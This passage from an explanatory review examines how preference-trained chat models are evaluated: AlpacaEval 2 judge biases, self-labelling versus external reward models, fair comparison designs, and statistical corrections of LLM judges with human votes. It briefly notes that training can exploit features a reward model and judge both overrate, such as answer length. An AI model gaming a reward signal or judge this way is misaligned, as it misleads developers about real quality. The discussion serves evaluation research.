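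In these runs, AlpacaEval 2 exposed the reward model's flaws, but it could do so only where its judge and the reward model disagreed. If both overrate some feature, training can exploit it without lowering the win rate. So although GPT-4 Turbo rated step 150 the best of the tested checkpoints, people might have preferred an earlier or later one. In Frick and colleagues' study, voters saw no improvement from DPO on labels from a reward model with the same name. That experiment used a different seed and a much shorter training run, so it doesn't refute the Qwen result, but it is a reason to check that result with human votes.

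### A 4-billion-parameter model against GPT-4 Turbo

A score of 80.9% means that GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, prefers the small model's answers to its own about four times out of five, after the correction for length. The baseline model dates from November 2023, and most of the instructions are simple. Small models had improved a great deal by 2025, so one of them may well write better short chat answers than the best model of 2023. Qwen3-4B was already ahead of the baseline before the extra training.

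AlpacaEval 2 hardly tests knowledge or long, difficult work, so the 4B model's score doesn't show that it knows more or would do better at such work. The old baseline also makes the score less informative about current models, because two models that each beat it four times out of five could still differ widely when compared with each other.

### Better answers or the judge's taste?

These two readings are hard to separate because people share some of the judge's preferences. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each turn the same NVIDIA base model into a chat assistant, then collected blind human votes on the results. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes, and lists and bold type also helped. A model that learns to write fuller, better-organised answers may do better with both the judge and its users for the same reason.

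Tests with a language-model judge agreed well with people in that study. Across the ten models, the rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.95 for WildBench and 0.85 for Arena-Hard v2, but only 0.10 for the AIME 2026 mathematics problems. AlpacaEval was not among the 20 benchmarks, but it resembles the two that agreed best with people. Human votes did not reliably reflect mathematical ability. The model with the highest AIME score ranked eighth in the human votes, partly because its long reasoning often left room for only a short answer. SimPO's place on Chatbot Arena therefore couldn't have ruled out a loss in mathematics, though the separate mathematics tests did rule it out for Gemma.

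The agreement did not hold for changes in a single model. In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its model and trained it for three more days. Eight of the ten models moved closer to NVIDIA's own assistant in human ratings adjusted for style. The changes in human ratings had no clear relation to changes in benchmark performance (a correlation of −0.19). Huang and colleagues measured that performance over 12 varied benchmarks, and scores on most of them barely changed, so the correlation is not evidence against chat tests in particular. But comparisons of training methods also depend on changes in one model, and the evidence that benchmarks agree with people about such changes is much weaker.

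Blind voters preferred several of the models trained on external reward models' labels, even after adjustment for length and formatting, so the judge's taste alone can't explain these models' gains. The size of the gains on AlpacaEval 2 is also hard to explain by real improvement alone, because DPO on ArmoRM's labels raises the score more than a ninefold increase in model size does. Neither Frick and colleagues' experiment nor SimPO's entry on Chatbot Arena included a model trained on its own labels, so people might see a smaller or larger gap between self-improving methods and those that use external reward models than the judge does.

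## How can training methods be compared fairly?

Papers often use one AlpacaEval 2 score to support claims about an algorithm, a source of labels and a finished model. Each claim needs its own comparison.

| Question | What differs | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Which algorithm is better? | the loss or training procedure | seed model, prompts, answers, labels, tuning effort |
| Which labeller is better? | the source of the rankings | seed model, prompts, answers, algorithm, tuning effort |
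| Which recipe gives the best model? | anything the developer chooses | the test, and the budget if cost matters |

### What published comparisons hold fixed

A comparison of training methods can be unfair even when they use the same labels. In *InSPO*, Li, Lan and Qi (2025) modified five losses to give the model the rejected answer as context when it learns the preferred one, and vice versa. They built their preference data with SimPO's recipe. For the unmodified losses, they evaluated checkpoints released by Meng and colleagues. They trained the modified versions themselves for three epochs, whereas SimPO's recipe uses one.

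On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the modification did not change the LC win rates of DPO and SimPO but raised ORPO's by 7.2 points. Training plain ORPO for three epochs would show how much of that gain comes from the new loss. Zhao and colleagues' DPO score rose by 5.7 points when they trained for three epochs and adjusted the settings.

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, handled the labeller more carefully by reporting results with both PairRM, the reward model behind the baselines, and a stronger one called FsfairX. Their method, LARPO, trains on ranked lists of answers instead of single pairs.

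Almost all of LARPO's apparent 10.9-point lead over SimPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct came from the use of a different reward model. LARPO's best LC win rate was 43.0% with FsfairX, while SimPO's was 32.1% with PairRM. When LARPO also used PairRM, its best score was 32.9%, only 0.8 points above SimPO's.

Comparing whole training recipes can be useful even when the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one step. Shi and colleagues started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B and reached 70.0% with instruction training, distillation and reference-guided self-labelling, while Qwen's own chat version of that model scored 29.9%. A developer could reasonably choose Shi and colleagues' recipe on this evidence, but could learn little from it about self-labelling, since much of the gain came from imitating DeepSeek-V3.

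### Is outside help unfair?

Developers building a chat model can legitimately use a freely available reward model, and labelling with one can take fewer evaluations than self-labelling. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, ArmoRM had to score 300,000 answers, while the self-labelling model had to make 600,000 comparisons. A paper that recommends a self-improving method for practical use should therefore compare it with training that uses the best reward model a developer could download.

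Yuan and colleagues had a different aim, which was to study how to supervise a model when no better labeller exists. They argue that superhuman agents will need superhuman feedback, and that reward models trained on human preferences may be limited by human performance. A stronger reward model would be a better labeller, so a higher score from using one is not an objection to their research. However, their experiments only simulate the lack of a better labeller, since GPT-4 was available and could have labelled the answers.

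Yuan and colleagues also raise a more testable possibility, that self-training could produce a better labeller than any reward model trained on the original human data alone. Testing this requires a comparison with a separate reward model trained on the same Open Assistant rankings. ArmoRM is unsuitable because it learned from many other preference datasets. Their main results compare the model with its own earlier versions and with models on the leaderboard. Lu and colleagues' URPO experiments come closer to the required test, since the URPO model and the separate reward model learned from the same five preference datasets.

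The right comparison depends on what a paper claims. A self-improving method can be valuable as research but a poor choice for a developer.

### Crossing algorithms with labellers

To study algorithms and labellers together, researchers can train a model for every combination of the two. The score of algorithm $a$ with labeller $\ell$ then has several parts:

$$s_{a\ell}=\mu+A_a+L_\ell+I_{a\ell}+\varepsilon$$

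Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $A_a$ is the algorithm's effect, and $L_\ell$ is the labeller's effect. The interaction $I_{a\ell}$ is the effect specific to that pairing of algorithm and labeller, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation in training and evaluation. If the interactions are large, which algorithm is better depends on the labeller.

Jin and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B without prior chat training show such an interaction. The contrastive loss sets the best answer against several poor ones, while LambdaRank adds up DPO's loss over all ordered pairs in the list. The LC win rates, in percent, were:

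| Loss | PairRM | FsfairX | Effect of the labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 31.6 | 41.5 | +9.9 |
| LambdaRank | 34.9 | 35.8 | +0.9 |
| LambdaRank's lead | +3.3 | −5.7 | |

FsfairX greatly helped one loss but barely helped the other. Part of this difference may be due to chance, because the two losses scored within about a point of each other on Mistral-7B-Instruct with either reward model.

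For self-improving methods, the labellers should include the model itself, a reward model trained only on the outside data that the self-labeller received, and a strong public reward model such as ArmoRM. In the first round, all of them can rank the same stored answers. In later rounds, each model writes its own answers, so researchers can fix only the prompts, the number of answers and the sampling settings. They should therefore report the first round separately.

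The number of answers sampled per prompt matters a great deal. Jin and colleagues sampled ten for LARPO but only two for their iterative DPO baseline. Under the normal-distribution model of labelling described earlier, the best of ten answers is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.56 for the best of two. LARPO therefore had an advantage that did not come from its loss.

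Tuning effort is equal when each combination gets the same number of trials, even if the settings differ. Shi and colleagues, for example, searched the same range of $\beta$ for each of their DPO runs. Researchers should use separate prompts to choose among the trials, then repeat the chosen setting with several random seeds.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows why repeated runs are necessary. It compares choosing which answer pairs to label at random with choosing them by the model's uncertainty. Each method was tested with several labellers, with the seed model, prompts and training budget kept fixed. Choosing by uncertainty took about 20 times as long per cycle as choosing at random and didn't consistently raise the win rate.

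Training Gemma-2B on random pairs labelled by Beaver, a safety reward model, lowered accuracy on seven standard tests by 9.6 points on average. The standard deviation was 15.9 points because some runs collapsed and others did not, so a single run could have shown either a severe drop or no harm.

Oh and colleagues measured win rates with the same model that labelled the training data. When that model was DeBERTa, a weak labeller, win rates often exceeded 90% even as accuracy on the standard tests fell by more than 10 points. A crossed design therefore needs a judge that did not label any of the training data, along with tests whose answers a program can check.

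NVIDIA's *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) varies the objective, the number of answers and the quality of the reward model in an artificial setting, where a known "ground-truth judge" replaces human annotators. This makes the labeller's errors easy to measure, but the results may not carry over to real human preferences.

Testing every combination of three algorithms and three labellers with three random seeds requires 27 final runs, plus tuning. A smaller experiment would train both the new algorithm and DPO on the model's own labels and on ArmoRM's. These four combinations would be enough to separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the labeller, which published comparisons tend to mix.

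### Listing the outside models and data

A fair comparison lists every outside model and dataset each method uses, not only the labeller. The table does this for two methods that their papers describe as self-improving or partly self-improving.

| Stage | Yuan and colleagues | Shi and colleagues, with references |
|---|---|---|
| Seed model | Llama 2 70B, pretrained | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, or Qwen2.5-7B with instruction training |
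| Answers to imitate | 3,200 human-written answers | DeepSeek-V3's answers to 60,000 prompts |
| Training in grading | 1,630 gradings that match human rankings | none |
| Training prompts | written by Llama 2-Chat 70B | UltraFeedback |
| Labels | the model itself | the model itself, with DeepSeek-V3's answers as references |
| Choice of checkpoint or settings | Claude 2, on 253 examples | a search over $\beta$ |

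Yuan and colleagues made an early attempt at disclosure by marking which rival models in their results table used proprietary training data or imitated stronger models. They left their own model unmarked. These two categories cover only the training targets, so they leave out the prompts from Llama 2-Chat and the use of Claude 2 to choose a checkpoint, both of which the paper describes elsewhere.

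The list should also name the disclosed sources behind each reward model, such as GPT-4's preferences in the case of PairRM.

### The share of the gap closed

Once the other conditions match, one ratio summarises how close self-labelling comes to an external labeller:

$$\text{share of the gap closed}=\frac{\text{self}-\text{start}}{\text{external}-\text{start}}$$

"Start" is the score before preference training, and the other two terms are the scores after training on each set of labels. For the distilled models that labelled their own answers without references, the calculation is:

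| Model | Start | Own labels | ArmoRM's labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 53.9 | 67.5 | 73.9 | 13.6 / 20.0 = 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.8 | 65.1 | 66.8 | 16.3 / 18.0 = 91% |

The ratio is more informative than the final scores because it excludes what the models had already learned from DeepSeek-V3, but it depends on the starting score. It rises from 68% to 87% when measured from Llama's score before distillation (25.0%), even though the labels are the same. This starting score makes the two runs look more alike because it counts the gain from distillation, which they share.

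A model's own labels can also give better results than an external labeller's. With references, Qwen's own labels closed 118% of the gap. The share closed also depends on the test. On Arena-Hard, it was 71% for Llama and 97% for Qwen without references.

The ratio is unstable when the gaps are small. If a second training run with ArmoRM's labels had scored two points lower on Qwen, the ratio would have been 102%, and if it had scored two points higher, about 82%. The ratio is not meaningful when the external labels lower the score, as Starling-RM-34B's did in the Meta-Rewarding experiments. Researchers should therefore report it with the three scores used to calculate it, the name of the external labeller and an interval that includes variation between training runs.

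### Correcting the judge with human votes

The earlier findings on preference leakage are a reason to add a judge unrelated to the labeller. But even an unrelated judge can repeat another's mistakes, and a majority vote doesn't remove errors that the judges share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that a specialised grading model made on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. Three language-model judges gave the same wrong verdict in 55.8% of cases, compared with a baseline of 27.5%.

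A sample of blind human votes can reveal such errors, and statistical methods can combine it with the judge's verdicts on the remaining questions. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare several ways to do this. Let $\theta$ be the share of questions on which people prefer model A to model B, and $p$ the share on which the judge does. When people prefer A, the judge agrees with probability $q_1$. When they prefer B, it agrees with probability $q_0$. Then

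$$p=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta),\qquad \theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

The second equation, the Rogan–Gladen correction, comes from medical testing. Suppose the judge prefers A on 60% of questions, with $q_1=0.85$ and $q_0=0.65$. The corrected win rate is $(0.60+0.65-1)/0.50$, or 50%, so the judge's preference for A came entirely from its uneven error rates.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) subtracts the judge's average error directly:

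$$\hat\theta=\hat p-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j-Y_j)$$

For each of the $m$ questions with a human vote, $Y_j$ is 1 if the person preferred A and 0 otherwise, and $\hat Y_j$ is the same for the judge. The term $\hat p$ is the judge's win rate for A on the other questions. Suppose the judge preferred A on 61% of the $m$ questions and people preferred it on 51%. If the judge's win rate for A on the other questions is 59%, the estimate is $59-(61-51)=49$%.

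A weighted version, PPI++, starts from the human result and uses the judge only to adjust it:

$$\hat\theta=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\hat p-\hat p_{\text{votes}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is A's win rate in the human votes and $\hat p_{\text{votes}}$ is the judge's win rate for A on the same questions. The weight $\lambda$ is larger when the judge is more informative. With the judge described above and 200 votes among AlpacaEval's 805 questions, the best weight is about 0.39, so the estimate is $51+0.39\times(59-61)$, or about 50%.

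Chen and colleagues' variance formulas show how much precision each method offers in this example:

| Method | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| The judge alone, 805 questions | 1.7, but 10 points too high on average |
| 200 human votes alone | 3.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 7.2 |
| PPI | 4.0 |
| PPI++ | 3.2 |
| Human votes on all 805 questions | 1.8 |

A judge that agrees with people 75% of the time adds little to 200 human votes. With the best weighting, it improves precision about as much as 50 more votes would. With the other two corrections, the estimate is less precise than one based on the votes alone. Even a human vote on every question leaves too much uncertainty to settle a two-point lead, so close comparisons need more questions or several human votes per question.

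Large judge biases are easier to detect. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a writing feature shortens texts and the judge prefers long ones. The judge's scores alone showed no measurable benefit from the feature, but after prediction-powered inference (PPI) with 15 human-labelled texts per condition, the results showed that it helped.

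These methods need human votes on a random sample of questions. If researchers choose the most interesting questions, the judge's errors on them may not represent its errors elsewhere. The formulas correct a plain average, such as the raw win rate, so they don't apply directly to the LC win rate, which comes from a regression.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make better use of a few human labels. The method estimates a model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together by maximum likelihood, but restricts the error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. In the paper's tests, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Estimating the error rates separately for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The paper also shows that fixing the error rates at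 wrong values leaves a bias that more data cannot remove, so the restriction carries a risk.

### Errors that differ between models

It would be cheaper to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every trained model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can reverse a comparison. Suppose a self-labelled model and an externally labelled one each face the same baseline, and the judge is more lenient towards the second model's style. For the first, $q_1=0.8$ and $q_0=0.7$. For the second, $q_1=0.9$ and $q_0=0.6$. The win rates, in percent, might be:

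| Win rate against the baseline | Self-labelled | Externally labelled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| According to people | 45.0 | 43.0 | −2.0 |
| According to the judge | 52.5 | 61.5 | +9.0 |
| Corrected with the first model's error rates | 45.0 | 63.0 | +18.0 |

The shared correction doubles the judge's false lead because it divides by $J=q_0+q_1-1$, which is 0.5 here. A less accurate judge has a smaller $J$, so the same mismatch causes a larger error.

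Fiedler found a reversal in real data, using biology questions from the MMLU-Pro exam. With Mistral Large as judge, $J$ was 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's, and a shared correction put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference between them. However, a difference of zero is not enough to justify a shared correction, as the table above shows with two models that have the same $J$.

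Preference training makes such mismatches likely, since it moves a model's answers towards what the labeller prefers and may change which mistakes the judge makes. Votes on the seed model's answers are therefore a poor basis for correcting the trained model's score. To compare two trained models, researchers can have people and the judge compare their answers directly, which requires only one sample of votes. The correction still won't make a comparison fair if one model had more tuning or a stronger teacher.

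*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if human annotators make mistakes, a judge's estimated error rates measure its agreement with the annotators, not with the truth. Researchers can correct for this if they know how often the annotators are wrong and if, for any given true answer, human and judge errors are independent. The errors are not independent when both accept the same fluent but false answer. In that case, expert checks are a better basis for the correction on questions of fact than ordinary preference votes.
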